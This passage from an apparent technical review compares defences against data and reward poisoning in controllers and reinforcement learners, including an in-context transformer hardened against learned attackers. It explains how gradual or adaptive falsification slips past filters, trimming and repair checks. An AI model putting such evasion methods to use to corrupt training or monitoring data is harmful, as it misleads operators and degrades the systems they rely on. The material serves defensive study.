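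Robust regression applies the idea to fitting a model. It squares small residuals but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few wild readings distort the fit less. This would help against 200 invented temperatures that are each 5 °C off. It would not help with the power log in which every entry is multiplied by 3.5, because the residuals look normal, and the designer would end up with the same unstable controller as with least squares.

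In a trial of both kinds of attack, clipped gradients protected Pang and colleagues' image classifiers from a single poisoned batch but not from a long preparation. ANTIDOTE's robust measure of spread has the same weakness.

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, tested trimming against falsification that was both large and persistent. Their learners faced a five-armed bandit, a task without states in which the learner repeatedly picks one of five actions. Each action's average reward lay between 0 and 1, and single rewards varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. On a random 40% of the 500 steps, the attacker added a fixed amount that depended on the action. Within its budget, the attacker could subtract 2 from the best action's rewards and add 2 to the worst's, which would change each action's apparent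 average by 0.8.

The score was regret, the reward a learner lost compared with always taking the best action. Random choices would lose about 167. UCB, a standard algorithm that favours actions with high or uncertain averages, lost 88.1 under an attacker trained against it. A version that trims each action's rewards lost 82.5 under an attacker trained against that version. Without an attack, UCB lost 16.0 and the trimmed version lost 15.8. Trimming did no harm in that case, but it helped little under attack, because it removes a one-sided attack only if it discards at least as large a share of rewards from that end as the attacker falsified. Cutting 40% from each end would leave a fifth of the data.

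In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui used clipping and a filter to protect a wireless controller whose reward is a data rate. The controller clips each reward to between −2 and 2, then discards it if it lies too many standard deviations from the mean of recently accepted rewards. The first comparisons use ten rewards collected before the attack.

In the trial, the attacker flipped the sign of the reward whenever the controller was performing well. Over ten repeated runs, the undefended controller settled on a poor policy, while the controller with the filter kept a higher and steadier data rate. Tashman and Cherkaoui present these results as curves and do not report how much the filter reduces performance when there is no attack.

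A rough calculation suggests that the filter could reject a considerable share of honest rewards. If these follow a normal distribution with a constant mean and the filter accepts anything within 2 sd, it rejects 4.6% of them at first. The accepted rewards have a smaller sd than the full set, so the limits tighten until they settle at about 1.45 true sd, where the filter rejects about 15% of honest rewards. With a limit of 1 sd, the tightening would never stop. Tashman and Cherkaoui report good results at 1 sd, so something in the running system, perhaps a long memory, must have slowed the tightening.

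They expect the filter to handle biased shifts, spikes and bursts as well, but they tested it only on sign flips, which are easy to tell from uncorrupted rewards. They also tested an attack that shrinks rewards, but without the defence. When the attacker acted only while performance was very high, shrinking did more harm than flipping. A reward multiplied by 0.9 would often pass the filter and would then enter the moving baseline that the filter uses to judge later rewards.

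Limiting the influence of a source relies on comparing sources with each other instead of comparing a value with its own past. If five thermometers hang in one room, their readings differ by chance with a standard deviation (sd) of 0.1 °C, and the controller uses the median, an attacker who controls one of them can move the median by only about 0.03 °C on average, whether the false reading jumps or creeps. Capping each source's share of the training data similarly protects a learner that pools data. By Kloft and Laskov's theorem, a 3 sd filter and a 10% share would limit the expected shift to about 0.33 sd.

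Both measures require the operator to know which data the same party controls. Spammers can evade a per-account cap by opening many accounts, and an intruder in the gateway that collects all five thermometers' readings controls the median completely.

### Data the attacker cannot reach

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, proved that sometimes no calculation on the recording can reveal an attack if the designer does not know how the sensors relate to the state of the plant. In their setting, the recorded inputs and some of the sensor files are in protected storage, and the attacker may change the other files in any way.

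The proof constructs two histories that produce identical recorded data. Suppose a protected thermometer hangs in the living room and an unprotected one in the hall. In one history, the hall thermometer picks up some of the living room's warmth, and the attacker subtracts 0.3 times the living room's deviation from every recorded hall reading. In the other, the hall thermometer hangs further away and picks up less warmth, and nobody alters the file. A detector that sees only the files must either accept both recordings or reject both.

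This result is more general than Tsuboi and colleagues', which concerns changes that preserve one particular anomaly score, because it covers every possible test. More unprotected sensors do not help, and neither does knowing how many of them the attacker has reached, but knowing where the sensors are does. This is why the median of five thermometers works when the operator knows they share a room. The result would also not hold if the operator had a long enough stretch of data that the attacker was known to have left alone.

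Shinohara and colleagues also concluded that a designer who wants the best guaranteed worst-case performance can ignore the unprotected files, because they do not improve that guarantee. They further concluded that no design based on the recording can guarantee that an unprotected output will stay within its safety limits, so operators should protect the record of every sensor that has such a limit. Operators can use encryption, authentication or physical security, but protecting every sensor is often too expensive.

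Their remedy, Secure DeePC, builds on data-enabled predictive control, which plans directly from stored trajectories without fitting a model. It has three steps:

- The controller starts with the protected data alone and adds a small random signal to its inputs, so that the plant's behaviour varies enough to learn from.
- From live measurements, which the method assumes are honest, the controller learns how to calculate the unprotected outputs from recent inputs and protected outputs.
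- It applies that calculation to the old recording, which reconstructs the true values. Subtracting them from the stored file reveals the attack, and the controller then plans with the repaired recording.

The trial used a simulated cart that balances a pendulum. The recording held 120 samples, taken at ten per second. The files for the cart's position and the pendulum's angle were safe, but the attacker subtracted the position from every entry in the velocity file. Shinohara and colleagues ran three controllers 20 times each from different starting positions.

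| Controller | Result over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary version, using the poisoned recording | Diverged every time |
| Protected data only | Followed its targets but broke the velocity limit |
| Secure DeePC | Broke the velocity limit slightly at the start, then kept to every limit |

The theory guarantees enough variation for the repair after 39 steps, or about four seconds, so the drawback was a short period without control over the velocity. However, the simulation had no sensor noise, and the random signal was at most 0.0001 newtons, while the controller could apply up to 5. With real sensors the signal would have to be much larger, and Shinohara and colleagues say that noise would rule out an exact repair. The protected sensors must also provide enough information to work out the whole state.

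The proof covers any edit to the stored files, large or small, but the trial tested only one. The proof does not cover an attacker who is still active once the controller is in service. If the attacker also subtracted the position from the live velocity readings, the controller would learn a calculation that reproduced the poisoned file, and the comparison would not reveal the attack.

### Learners that expect corruption

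Some algorithms tolerate false data and limit the loss it causes. In bandit theory, the usual measure of falsification is the corruption level C, the sum over rounds of the largest change to any reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) reviews how regret guarantees under corruption improved. The bound for a 2018 algorithm was the ordinary regret multiplied by about KC, where K is the number of actions, while the bound for a 2019 algorithm was the ordinary regret plus about KC. With three actions, C = 50 and an ordinary regret of 100, the bound falls from about 15,000 to about 250, ignoring constants and logarithms.

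The total corruption C is 50 whether the attacker changes 50 rewards by 1 each or 1,000 rewards by 0.05 each, so these guarantees are the same for a burst and a gradual attack of the same total size. But if the gradual attack continues at 0.05 per round, C grows in proportion to time, and so does the upper bound on the loss.

Learners whose actions share features face a tighter limit. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) gives a regret bound that grows as C√T over T rounds for a learner that knows C in advance. Ignoring other factors, this bound guarantees nothing once C exceeds √T. Over 10,000 rounds, that limit is 100, an average change of 0.01 per round.

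Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' protected tasks have a similar gap. They resist only attacks whose total falsification grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so they do not resist a gradual attacker who changes every episode slightly.

#### Widening the margin of error

A limit on each change suits gradual attacks better than a limit on the total change. *Regret Bounds for LQ Adaptive Control Under Database Attacks (Extended Version)* (Chekan and Langbort, 2020) studies a controller that keeps learning a linear model like the one in the one-room example. The controller computes a confidence set, a range of models that very probably contains the true one, and acts on the model in that set with the lowest predicted cost. Without an attack, its regret grows only as √T.

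The attacker changes state values in the learner's database, each by no more than a known bound. It alters only older entries, because someone might check new ones when they arrive. The controller's live readings stay correct.

A simple average shows why the ordinary confidence set fails. If every reading is 0.1 sd too high, the average stays 0.1 sd too high as readings accumulate, but the 95% interval around it keeps shrinking. After about 400 readings, the interval misses the true value half the time. Chekan and Langbort's correction widens the set using only the bound on the falsification. Here, that means adding 0.1 sd to each side of the interval. After 10,000 readings the interval is ±0.12 sd instead of ±0.02 sd, but it still contains the true value.

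They simulated the uncorrected controller 50 times for 8,000 steps, and its regret appeared to grow linearly. Beforehand, they had thought that wrong estimates could cause wrong inputs and make matters worse, or that fresh measurements could correct the learner. The simulation supports the first possibility. However, the example system keeps only a thousandth of its state from one step to the next, so the best controller does almost nothing, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real room.

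Chekan and Langbort describe the corrected controller's regret as linear in their introduction and as sub-linear later. A range that never narrows would normally cause a small loss at every step, which makes regret linear. The controller would also incur this loss when nobody attacks, because it cannot detect whether it is under attack. The guarantee does not cover a burst that exceeds the assumed bound, so the method would also need clipping or a range check.

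#### Using what is known about the attacker

A learner can also exploit an attacker's strategy. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, considered attackers who change the rewards as little as possible while making their chosen policy the best by a certain margin. The learner sees only the poisoned rewards and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across all the true rewards that could have produced them.

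Suppose two actions appear to earn 0.4 and 0.6, and the learner is designed for an attacker that always leaves a gap of 0.2 between them. The observed gap is exactly 0.2, so the data may have been falsified. The true rewards could be 0.4 and 0.6 with no attack, or 1 and 0 with each moved by 0.6. A learner that picks each action half the time earns 0.5 in both cases and in every case between them. One that always picks the apparently better action earns 0.6 if there was no attack and 0 if the true rewards are 1 and 0. The defence therefore earns 0.1 less when there is no attack.

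The smallest attack can be spread thinly over the whole recording, so this approach does not need false values to stand out. Banihashem and colleagues proved guarantees for learners that know the attacker's margin and for learners that do not, and supported them with simulations. The guarantees assume that the attacker changes the data no more than necessary. If the attacker left a larger margin than the learner allowed for, the poisoned data would look genuine.

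*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) deals with attackers who adjust to the defence. The defender chooses a setting for its defence in each round using Exp3, a standard method for choosing among options whose payoffs an opponent may control. Over T rounds, the defender's extra loss relative to the best single setting in hindsight grows only as √T. Ignoring constants, the average extra loss per round is about 10% of a round's reward after 100 rounds and 1% after 10,000. This guarantee is of little use if no single setting works well against the attacker.

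#### Training against simulated attackers

Sasnauskas and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on many related tasks instead of designing a rule by hand. On a new task, the transformer reads the record of its actions and rewards so far and picks the next action, without changing its weights. False rewards in that record mislead it much as they mislead an ordinary learner.

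To harden the transformer, they added a second stage of training on 200 tasks at once. In each task, a separate attacker learned to do the most damage it could, while the transformer learned to find the best action from the poisoned record. The table gives the regret on the five-action bandit after 400 rounds of this training, with 40% of the steps poisoned. The attackers in the last two columns learned by attacking the hardened transformer. The trimmed and Thompson rows show ordinary algorithms (Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is the best).

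| Learner | No attack | Fixed change per action | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained against fixed changes | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Transformer, trained against adaptive attacks | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Transformer, no attack in training | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 106.3 | 90.2 |
| Trimmed UCB | 15.8 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

The hardened transformers did far better against the kind of attacker they had trained against. The one trained against fixed changes gained almost nothing against an adaptive attacker, though the margins of error there are wide, at about ±20. In runs without an attack, the transformer trained against adaptive attacks had more than twice the regret of Thompson sampling. Against random changes, both hardened transformers did slightly worse than every other learner in the table, with 39.7 and 41.4 compared with 32.0 for trimmed UCB.

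Part of the advantage probably comes from practice on tasks of the same type. Sasnauskas and colleagues point out that knowing the range of likely tasks lets a learner discount implausible rewards. False rewards 2 units away from an average between 0 and 1 are very implausible. A simple range check would remove many of them, but none of the ordinary algorithms had one.

Without an attack, the hardened transformer collected a total reward of 267 on a small grid with two goals, about 13% less than the ordinary transformer's 307. Under attacks tuned to each model, the hardened transformer collected 242 and the ordinary one 144. Two conventional learners, given 100 episodes of practice in each environment, lost little reward to attacks tuned against them.

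The training requires someone to supply the correct action for each practice task. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the correct actions with the second-best action, regret rose from 24 to 41 under attack and from 13 to 26 in runs without an attack. Wu and colleagues also note in their survey that adversarial training needs a lot of computation, which could rule it out for a controller in a thermostat.

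These attacks were large and lasted the whole task, so they fit neither the one-shot nor the gradual pattern. A small persistent attack on the same bandit could help the attacker as much. Suppose it lowers every reward for the best action by 0.1 and raises every reward for the second best by 0.1, with each shift a third the size of the noise. If the actions' average rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, this reverses the order of the two in about two-thirds of tasks. A learner that treated its data as accurate would lose about 29 in reward over 500 steps, in addition to what it would ordinarily lose while learning, and no single reward would look odd.

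### Operator practice

Operators can combine these methods with routines that do not depend on the learning algorithm. Experiments on poisoning support a few of these routines, but the support for the rest is mainly argument.

A detector can use a fixed reference alongside a moving baseline. The moving baseline catches sudden changes without raising an alarm every season, and the fixed reference catches gradual changes that the baseline has absorbed. Zhu and colleagues' image experiments support using a fixed reference, because older copies of the model exposed false images better than recent ones. The experiments did not test the two methods together. When only the fixed reference raises an alarm, someone has to look for the cause, for instance by holding a separate thermometer next to the sensor, because simply resetting the reference each time would turn it into another moving baseline.

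**Long and short windows.** Suppose an operator averages hourly readings with a standard deviation (sd) of 1 and raises an alarm when the average is 3 standard errors from normal. A burst that adds 2 sd for six hours moves a six-hour average by 4.9 standard errors but a monthly average by only 0.4. A steady bias of 0.2 sd moves the six-hour average by only 0.5 standard errors but the monthly one by 5.4. The operator therefore needs the short window to detect the burst and the long one to detect the bias. Kravchik and colleagues' experiments with water-plant monitors give some support for using two windows, since a pair resisted gradual poisoning better than either alone. However, both of their windows lasted only seconds. Each extra window also adds false alarms unless the operator raises the thresholds.

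**A trial before release.** An operator can test a retrained controller under supervision before relying on it. If the one-room controller with K = 15 started half a degree off target, the deviation would be 2.4 °C after six hours, so an evening would be enough to reject it. A controller that uses 5% more energy is much harder to detect. If daily heating use varies by 20% around what the weather predicts, the operator would need about 64 days to see a 5% rise at two standard errors. Detection in a trial depends on how the poisoning changed the controller, not on whether the attack was gradual or one-shot, but gradual attacks are more likely to aim for small losses.

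**Authentication.** A sensor can attach a code to each reading that only the holder of a secret key can compute, so altering the reading later, in transit or in storage, invalidates the code. Including a time stamp also exposes old readings that are sent again. Because the code verifies a reading's source rather than its size, it should work equally well against burst and gradual attacks. It would stop Chekan and Langbort's attacker, who edits old database entries, provided the controller checks the codes whenever it learns. An attacker could still manipulate the readings by opening a window, warming the sensor by hand or compromising the sensor itself.

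In watermarking, the operator adds a small secret random signal to the inputs and checks that the readings respond to it. Invented readings will not respond correctly unless the attacker can see the inputs. In the one-room example, random changes of half a kilowatt would take about 23 days to produce a response of four standard errors, given the model's hourly error of 0.41 °C. Changes of 2 kilowatts would take about 34 hours but would make the heating swing noticeably. A gradual attacker who adds a small offset to true readings would pass the check, because those readings still contain the true response.

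After a burst, the operator can restore the controller saved the day before. After a gradual attack, the last clean version may be hard to identify. If a CUSUM test takes 24 days to detect a small bias, copies from only the past week would all have been trained on false data. The operator also has to remove the false readings from the log, or the controller will learn from them again at the next update. Kloft and Laskov's proof for a detector that reloads a safe state supports restoring a saved version, but it assumes that the reloaded state is clean, which a copy saved during Pang and colleagues' preparation phase would not be.

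In the table, "untested" means none of the studies described so far ran the trial, and the words after it give the expected result.

| Defence | Large sudden falsification | Small persistent falsification | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped updates | Worked on image classifiers | Failed on image classifiers | Slower learning |
| Trimmed averages | Untested, should work if few samples are false | Untested, should fail | Almost none in a bandit trial |
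| Robust regression | Untested, should work on data that do not fit the model | Untested, should fail | Slightly less precise estimates |
| Running reward filter | Worked on repeated sign flips | Untested, should fail | Not reported |
| Median of several sensors | Untested, should work | Untested, should work | More sensors |
| Protected records and clean live data | Worked on one edit of a stored file | Untested, proof covers stored data only | A limit broken briefly |
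| Widened confidence set | Untested, no guarantee above the assumed bound | Guarantee within the bound | Lasting uncertainty |
| Learner trained against attackers | Untested as a burst, worked on large changes to 40% of steps | Untested, doubtful | Regret of 13.8 to 21.3, against 12.1 untrained |
| Fixed reference beside moving baseline | Untested as a pair, should work | Older model copies exposed a slow preparation | Alarms over genuine drift |
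| Long and short windows | Untested, should work | Two short windows made poisoning harder | More false alarms |
| Trial before release | Untested, should expose instability | Untested, weak on small losses | Delay |
| Authentication | Untested, should work on altered data | Untested, should work on altered data | Equipment and key management |
| Watermarking | Untested, should expose invented readings | Untested, should miss small offsets | Swings in the input |
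| Stored versions | Untested, should work | Untested, needs old copies | Some honest learning lost |
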